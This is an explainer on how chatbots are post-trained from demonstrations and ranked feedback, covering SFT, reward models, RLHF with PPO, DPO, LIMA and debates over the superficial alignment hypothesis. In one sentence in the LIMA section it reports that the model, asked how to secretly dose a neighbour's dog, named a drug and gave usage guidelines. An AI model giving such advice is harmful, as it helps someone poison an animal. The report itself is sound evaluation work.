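# Training chatbots on demonstrations and on ranked feedback

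## What are demonstrations and ranked feedback, and where do they enter a chatbot's training?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model (a program that produces text one small piece at a time) that its developers have trained further to answer users' messages. For this further training, developers have relied mainly on two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt (the text a user types in) paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Ranked feedback is a judgement that orders two or more answers to the same prompt from best to worst. People supplied both when OpenAI set the pattern in 2022, but other language models now supply a large share. Much of a chatbot's behaviour, including its tone and usefulness, comes from these data and therefore depends on who wrote and judged the answers.

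### Tokens and the base model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A token is often a whole common word, but it can also be a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer string. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred such steps.

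The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished version, and building the base model took about 47 of them. Post-training, the work of turning a base model into something that answers people, fitted into roughly nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

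A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any training as an assistant. It has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code, but it continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be an answer. In an example from *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)". This is a good prediction by the standard of pretraining, because questions like that often appear on exam papers, followed by the number of marks.

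People who used base models learned to work around this by typing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes invented but realistic examples of what OpenAI's customers sent to plain GPT-3. One is a numbered list of baby names for a boy that has Alfred first and Theo second, then stops after the number three. A customer of the later, trained model could just ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

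### One prompt, a written answer and a ranking

Suppose the prompt is: "How long should I boil an egg if I want the yolk soft?"

To make a demonstration, a person called the demonstrator reads the prompt and writes the answer the chatbot ought to give. She might write, "Lower the egg into boiling water, leave it for six minutes, then hold it under cold water so that it stops cooking." The prompt and her answer together make one demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of her answer, token by token, just as pretraining did for web pages, but on a far smaller and more selective body of text.

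The demonstrator made several small choices. She gave one figure instead of a range, skipped the greeting, and left out the advice that some people should avoid runny yolks. Another demonstrator would have chosen differently. The training data includes the choices but not the reasons for them.

In ranked feedback, a person, here called the rater, orders replies that a model has already generated. Suppose the model generates four replies to the egg question. The first gives six minutes and the cold water. The second gives the same advice after three paragraphs on the history of breakfast. The third gives twelve minutes, which makes a hard yolk. The fourth is only another question, about how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk, which is the kind of output a base model produces. Most raters would probably put the short correct reply first and the long correct one second. Careful raters could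 disagree about the order of the other two, because the twelve-minute reply addresses the question but would overcook the egg, while the stray question is no answer but misleads nobody.

Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and training uses these comparisons. It usually ignores how much better one answer is than another. Some early projects asked raters to mark on an eight-step scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but reduced each mark to a simple choice between the two before training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, distinguishes rankings from ratings, which score each answer separately. Developers mostly train on rankings. Lambert also points out that the top-ranked answer is often just the best of those on offer, so it may still be a bad answer.

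Demonstrations and ranked feedback differ most in where the text comes from. A demonstration brings in text from outside the model, whereas in ranked feedback the model or a closely related one has typically written all the candidate answers, and the rater only ranks them. Developers call these answers on-policy data when they come from the model being trained. Lambert describes it as an important assumption in the field that preference data should be on-policy, because each model has its own patterns of writing and judgements about a closely related model carry over better. A ranking therefore loses some of its value if a new model would never produce the replies being compared. Demonstrations do not have this restriction, so a good answer about eggs written in 2022 remains usable for next year's model.

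Demonstrations also take more effort to produce than rankings. Lambert and CSET both note that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. The difference is small for a question about boiled eggs, but much larger for a request like one in OpenAI's sample prompts, to write rap lyrics on the topics in a news article. Many people who couldn't write a decent verse can still pick the best of four.

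### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI combined the two kinds of data in InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues presented in 2022. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already used human comparisons in 2017 to train simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summarizing text. InstructGPT extended it to more or less anything a customer might ask.

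To train a model to follow instructions, OpenAI needed examples of instructions, but customers rarely sent any to plain GPT-3 because it handled them badly. OpenAI therefore had contractors write both the prompts and the answers. The contractors made up some tasks themselves, wrote other prompts that included a few worked examples, and based others on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service. In early 2021, OpenAI gave customers access to a first model trained on these demonstrations. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from what customers typed into this model on a web page where OpenAI warned them that it might train on their prompts.

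In the demonstration stage, contractors wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted, and could skip a prompt if the task was too unclear.

For the next stage, the researchers generated between four and nine answers to each prompt, mostly using models already trained on demonstrations. A contractor rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers, allowing ties. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much raters would like the answer.

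The last stage was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model from the demonstration stage answered a fresh prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needed no labels from contractors, because the reward model applied what it had learned from their judgements on one set of prompts to answers to prompts that no rater had seen. Training a model on human rankings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new rankings on the improved model and training a new reward model on them.

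| Stage | What contractors did | Training prompts | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Wrote an answer | 12,725 | 11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers |
| Reward model | Ranked four to nine answers | 33,207 | 6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | Customers only |

These numbers count prompts, and they round to the commonly quoted figures of 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000. Since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, the reward model learned from roughly ten times as many comparisons as the table has prompts. The number of demonstrations overstates the amount of separate writing behind it, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by varying the worked examples in it.

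The demonstrations were also short. Answers to the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 tokens or fewer. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Multiplying these averages by the number of demonstrations, including those OpenAI held back for checking, gives a total of a little over 600,000 tokens, about as much text as four or five novels.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write the demonstrations and rank the answers. The same contractors also did the main evaluations of the finished models. If they shared a preference, such as for answers of a certain length or politeness, the model could have learned it from both the demonstrations and the rankings, and the evaluations would have been unlikely to catch it. As a partial check, OpenAI also used a second group of raters who had produced no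 training data.

### How the pipeline has changed

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published recipe for post-training, describes InstructGPT's sequence as the standard for early work and says that developers have since moved towards several rounds of training and a mixture of human and machine-written data. In Ettinger and colleagues' open pipeline (2025), language models write most of the demonstrations. Lambert, in a chapter that covers developments up to 2026, reports that human effort now goes largely into prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. The reward has also changed for mathematics, code and some kinds of instruction, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning can use the result directly, without a reward model standing in for a human rater. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

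The Allen Institute published the data for each stage of Olmo 3's training, so readers can follow the order of the stages. The base model goes through pretraining, then a shorter "midtraining" on selected material, then training on very long documents. The developers deliberately include some instructions with answers in midtraining, so the base model has already been trained on a few demonstrations before post-training begins. This makes the distinction between base model and chatbot a little less clear than it was for GPT-3.

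Post-training then goes from supervised fine-tuning to ranked pairs to reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 family has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version for ordinary chat. For Think, the developers gathered about 2.27 million examples. Many of the chat prompts came from real people's conversations with chatbots, but two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the smaller Olmo 3 models stage by stage. It describes how Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million examples of its own, whose sources include OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

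The developers then train the model on around 260,000 ranked pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. To make many of these pairs, they send the same prompt to a large model and a very small one from the same family, and label the large model's answer as better. Nobody would read either reply to the egg question. For other pairs, an AI rater, a language model that compares answers, chooses the better one.

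In the final stage, a program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, runs code against tests, or checks that a reply obeys a stated constraint. For example, if the user had asked about the egg and wanted an answer under twenty words, the program could count the words. Because a program can't check whether six minutes was good advice, another language model scores replies to open questions like this between 0 and 1.

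Human judgement still influences this pipeline, even where no contractors are involved. OpenAI used RLHF to develop ChatGPT, as CSET notes, and Olmo 3 Instruct was trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models. It presumably learned some of the human raters' preferences from those answers.

It is also unclear how well Olmo 3 represents the chatbots most people use. Many newcomers leave out human rankings because they are expensive and awkward to collect. Lambert describes a small contract with a data company as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early data likely to be thrown away. Larger developers do pay for such data, and professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models. How those developers divide the work between human and AI raters is unknown. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with its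 full human preference data and the methods behind it.

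## Why do demonstrations make a chatbot easier to use?

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, a model is more likely to follow a question with an answer than with another question. SFT uses the same next-token training as pretraining, but developers format the text differently and count only some of the tokens toward the loss.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

The developer's software first puts each demonstration into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. For the egg demonstration, the layout has a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the demonstrator's answer, and a final marker called the end-of-turn token. When someone later uses the chatbot, the software puts their message into the same layout and stops right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.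 In the training text, an answer always follows that marker.

At every position in the demonstrated answer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. It bases these probabilities on the demonstrator's preceding words, even where it would have generated different ones. Suppose the demonstrator wrote "six" after "leave it for", and the model gives "six" a probability of 0.02, with most of the rest spread over words such as "about", "five" and "a". The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the right token's probability, which here is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss for that token falls to 0.51.

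For a whole answer, developers typically average the loss over its tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt in its template, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the answer's tokens up to position *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens in the full answer, including the end-of-turn token. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. The model still takes them as input, but developers usually don't train it to predict them, because the chatbot only needs to write the answers.

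In a gradient step, the software works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The model computes a raw score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The step pushes the right token's score up by an amount equal to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down by an amount equal to that token's probability. "Six" therefore gets an upward push of 0.98 when its probability is 0.02, but only 0.4 once its probability is 0.6. The next word, "minutes", was probably almost certain already, so it adds very little to the adjustment. Raising the probability of "six" from 0.02 to 0.6 usually takes many steps, each based on a batch of demonstrations.

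### What the user notices

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that when someone asks a base model a question, it tends to repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. After SFT, a user can type a plain question and expect an answer.

The reply also ends in a sensible place. A base model might follow "so that it stops cooking" with a question about omelettes. In training on demonstrations, the loss includes the end-of-turn token, so the model learns to give that token a high probability once an answer is complete. The chat software ends the reply when the token appears.

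Demonstrations also teach the model to follow a format, and a few can be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that an early version of their model couldn't reliably follow requests that specified the structure of the answer. They added six demonstrations with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings. The retrained model could then write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under the headings the user had asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans. The evidence is a handful of test questions, with no count of how often the model succeeded.

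### LIMA's thousand demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to know how few demonstrations a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned the version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 1,000 demonstrations, with no ranked feedback. The paper and the resulting model are both called LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

Of the thousand examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. From Stack Exchange they used only top answers with a score of at least 10, and removed those that were too short, too long, in the first person or dependent on other answers. They wrote their own answers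 in a single tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. The resulting set had varied prompts but answers in a fairly consistent style. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered these with full or partial refusals.

LIMA used a thousand demonstrations, far fewer than InstructGPT, but about the same amount of text. Its answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, many times the length of InstructGPT's. They add up to about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than InstructGPT's total, and wikiHow articles account for over half of them.

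To test LIMA, the researchers collected 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written demonstrations.

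The rival answers date from April 2023, so the result now matters mainly as history. It was also a little weaker than the headline percentages imply. They include ties, so workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. Different groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had significant contact beforehand and shared some assumptions. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers, they rated 50% excellent and failed 12%. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, they rated 45% excellent and failed 20%. LIMA replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA named a drug and gave guidelines for using it.

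The researchers then used a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to test which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored about half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also scored higher with the filtered answers than with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all respond to a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the Stack Exchange prompts, though they note that the two sites could differ in other ways. Training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange demonstrations made no clear difference.

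The grading instructions limit what we can conclude from that last result. Under them, only answers that are easy to follow because they use headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top mark, and correctness is not a listed criterion. A model could learn this layout from 2,000 demonstrations and have little left to gain on this scale, even if more demonstrations would have made it more accurate.

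LIMA's original training data contained no conversations with more than one exchange. The model could still refer back to earlier messages, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of this in pretraining.

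### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues generalised this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training, which they call "alignment", teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. LIMA's results fit the hypothesis, but they are indirect evidence, because they compare finished answers and don't show what changed in the model.

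Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their base models token by token. They had a fine-tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. Across 1,000 prompts, the base version of Llama 2 ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the base model would also have chosen most of the tokens in the breed's name, weight and length. The tokens it ranked lower were often words like "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. The fine-tuned model in this comparison, Llama 2's chat version, had also gone through RLHF, but two models trained only on demonstrations showed much the same pattern.

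The comparison favors the base model because it always gets the fine-tuned model's words to build on. On its own, the base model might never have started an answer. Even 8% of a 200-token reply is 16 tokens, and a different word near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get good answers from base models without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, precedes the user's message with a description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded most of the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT graded safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The weaker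 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its fine-tuned versions.

This is good evidence that strong base models can already do most of what these tests required. It doesn't show that demonstrations are unnecessary, because URIAL still uses three, in the prompt instead of the training data. Lin and colleagues also expect that tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need fine-tuning. A good prompt had been less effective on an older model. OpenAI's raters preferred GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt to plain GPT-3, but preferred the version fine-tuned on demonstrations to both.

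Other researchers have tried to find the smallest change that makes a base model behave like a chatbot. *Nudging* (2024) observes that base models are uncertain about the next token in the places where fine-tuning matters. On school mathematics problems, when the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the fine-tuned model chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reproduced the method with a large base model from the Llama 3 family. The base model wrote most of the text, but whenever its top token had a low probability, a much smaller fine-tuned model supplied a single word. Most of these words came early in the answer.

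Yang measured the effect with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, which is often two to five times higher for a base model than for its fine-tuned version. Yang concludes that a few stylistic words are enough to bring the base model's branching factor into the lower range. The helper was so small that it probably added little knowledge the large model lacked. But a base model's branching factor also falls as it writes, even after a string of random characters, so some of the drop would have happened without help.

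Work on the inside of the models is harder to interpret, because the layers that fine-tuning changes most may not be the ones where it helps most. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned models layer by layer. In a 32-billion-parameter model, a similarity score, where 1 means the same internal structure, stayed above 0.98 through most layers and dropped to about 0.94 in the last, so the change appeared to be mostly near the output. However, when the researchers fine-tuned only some layers on mathematics, training the middle layers gave the best results and training the top fifth, nearest the output, gave worse ones.

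### Gains that continue with more demonstrations

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and its successors had mostly tested chat, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned base Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of demonstrations for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, then measured performance on standard tests. The score P followed a power law in the number of demonstrations D, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for the model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, for example, each doubling would raise the score by about 7%. Scores keep rising past a thousand demonstrations, but each further gain of the same size takes more data.

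To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the mistakes in the wrong answers into types. Training on about 100 demonstrations achieved most of the total reduction in formatting errors. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand demonstrations and other copies on a thousand demonstrations of a single task. They then had GPT-4o choose between the copies' answers, using LIMA's comparison instructions.

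| Test | Correct after LIMA's data | Correct after task data | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the AI rater almost always preferred the model that gave about a third as many correct answers as the other. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to that model's chatbot-like style. The result weakens LIMA's case more than the power law does, because LIMA's main evidence also came from raters choosing between models' answers. Human raters might have noticed more of the errors, but Zhou and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 broadly agreed with their human raters.

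It is less clear that the mathematics demonstrations taught the model anything new. They show it how to break a problem into smaller questions before giving the answer, and a base model may already be able to do the arithmetic but fail to lay it out this way. Its score could rise because it gained a new ability or because it made better use of one it had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

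Models that write out long reasoning before they answer raise a similar difficulty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied Lin and colleagues' method to a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. In ordinary chatbots, disagreement with the base model fades as the answer gets longer. But the share of tokens on which the reasoning model differed from a small base model fell to about 20%, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. The base model's size alone doesn't explain this, because an equally small model with similar reasoning training disagreed with the reasoning model much less throughout.

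Many of the differences were at the beginnings of sentences, in words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues call these words stylistic, yet conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. Both claims can be true, because a stylistic word like "wait" can lead into a check that catches a mistake and so affects whether the answer is right.

### A restatement in terms of program length

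Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues never defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate. The complexity of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. When the program can also use a model's weights, the definition becomes:

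$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here *T* is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and *P* a program, whose length doesn't include the weights. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. The restated hypothesis is that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

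This measure lets the researchers compare several kinds of evidence. The program can contain a prompt, as in URIAL, a few demonstrations and the code to fine-tune on them, as in LIMA, or a small set of extra weights. In each case the researchers compress the contents and count the bits.

Some of the programs were tiny. On GSM8K, the three base models initially answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of questions correctly. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 model from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The Olmo 3 checkpoints came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so the instructions that the developers add in midtraining can't explain these results.

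The best scores took more information. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its maximum score on GSM8K. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off only with a program of around 6 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model. On this account, post-training takes performance that was possible but hard to reach and makes it available with a short prompt. It also raised the maximum score, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3, though the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

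Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by separating a high score from the highest possible one. A few kilobytes may be enough for a high score, while the highest possible score may take far more data. This reconciles the two sets of results by weakening the original claim. The new version sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be or how good a "high" score must be, so it would be hard to refute with any single measurement. The measured lengths are also upper bounds, since someone could always find a shorter program.

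The case for the hypothesis is fairly strong for ordinary chat, where a good base model needs few demonstrations to answer, keep to a format and stop. Further demonstrations clearly help with mathematics and long reasoning, but researchers still disagree about whether they add ability or make existing ability more reliable.

### Why more training helped after the loss got worse

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's first stage for 16 epochs, or passes through all the demonstrations. After one epoch, the models were overfitting as measured by validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations held back from training. They continued to fit the training demonstrations more closely but got worse at predicting the held-back ones. Developers would normally stop there, but with more epochs, human raters liked the models' answers better and the reward model gave them higher scores.

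Zhou and colleagues saw the same with LIMA. As training went on, perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, increased on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, but ChatGPT gave LIMA's answers higher grades.

Validation loss can rise while a model's answers improve, because the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to one particular answer, and most prompts have many good answers. Suppose two held-out demonstrations answer the egg question, one beginning with "Lower" and the other with "Boil". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.3 after one epoch, the loss on each is 1.20. The remaining 0.4 is spread over other openings, including the start of another question. Now suppose that after several more epochs the model gives "Lower" 0.9 and "Boil" 0.01. The average loss nearly doubles, to 2.36, because the loss is a negative logarithm, which is large for a probability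 as low as that of "Boil". But the chance of any other opening has dropped from 40% to 9%, so the user is more likely to get a proper answer.

Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits what Yang found about narrowing. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, but by only 14.9% in the 13-billion-parameter version. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model and how its developers trained it.

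Neither team could trust the loss to decide which version of the model to keep. Zhou and colleagues read answers to 50 held-out prompts and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs. OpenAI chose the version whose answers scored highest with the reward model. That reward model was trained on contractors' rankings, so the rankings influenced InstructGPT before reinforcement learning began.

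## How does ranked feedback change a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses rankings to train a reward model, then uses that model's scores to train the chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the rankings.

### From a ranking to a score

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers gave between 6 and 36 pairs each. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

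The reward model starts as a copy of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers replace its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and answer. This number is the reward, written *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*.

A ranking gives only an order, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂:

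$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the short correct answer about the egg 1.2 and the long correct one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater would choose the short answer 69% of the time. Equal scores give an even split, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

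Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y*_w is the answer the rater preferred (the winner), *y*_l is the other (the loser), and 𝔼 means the average over all the pairs in the data. The loss uses the same negative logarithm as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applied to a rater's choice instead of the next token. It is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the short egg answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she chose the long one. In the second case, training raises the long answer's score and lowers the short answer's.

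If 69 out of 100 raters prefer the short answer, the loss on their choices is lowest when its score is 0.8 higher than the other answer's. The difference in scores can therefore reflect what share of raters prefer an answer, even though each comparison records only which answer one rater preferred. In practice, a pair rarely has more than a few raters, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

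The Bradley-Terry model is also a simplification. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that preferences change over time, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce her choices. The score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length in one number, so a score of 0.4 for the long egg answer doesn't show whether the problem was its length or the history of breakfast it included.

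Even so, reward models predict choices about as well as raters agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Reward models can also respond to meaning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then swapped the roles of the people described in human-written summaries. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time.

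### From scores to different answers

In the next stage, the developer freezes the reward model and trains the chatbot. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the chatbot writes the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training looks for the π that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

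The first term is the average reward, taken over prompts *x* and over answers *y* that the chatbot itself generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, in which π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. The KL divergence, *D*_KL, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the chatbot's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the chatbot concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

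Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. For most of their models, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term that rewarded the chatbot for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Without it, reinforcement learning had lowered performance on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English.

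The software can't optimise this objective the way it optimises the loss on a demonstration. Generating an answer means picking one token after another, and these picks are discrete, so there is no smooth path from a tiny change in the weights to the score of the finished text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses trial and error instead:

1. The chatbot generates answers to a batch of prompts.
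2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, called the value function, estimates what score to expect. If an answer did better than expected, PPO raises the probability of its tokens, and if it did worse, PPO lowers them.
4. The updated chatbot generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

PPO also limits how far each update can move the chatbot from its recent version. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, which always compares the chatbot with the model it started from. All this generating and scoring takes a lot of computing power. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days, or the equivalent) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer this way.

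### What the best solution looks like

The objective has an exact best solution, which PPO only approximates:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

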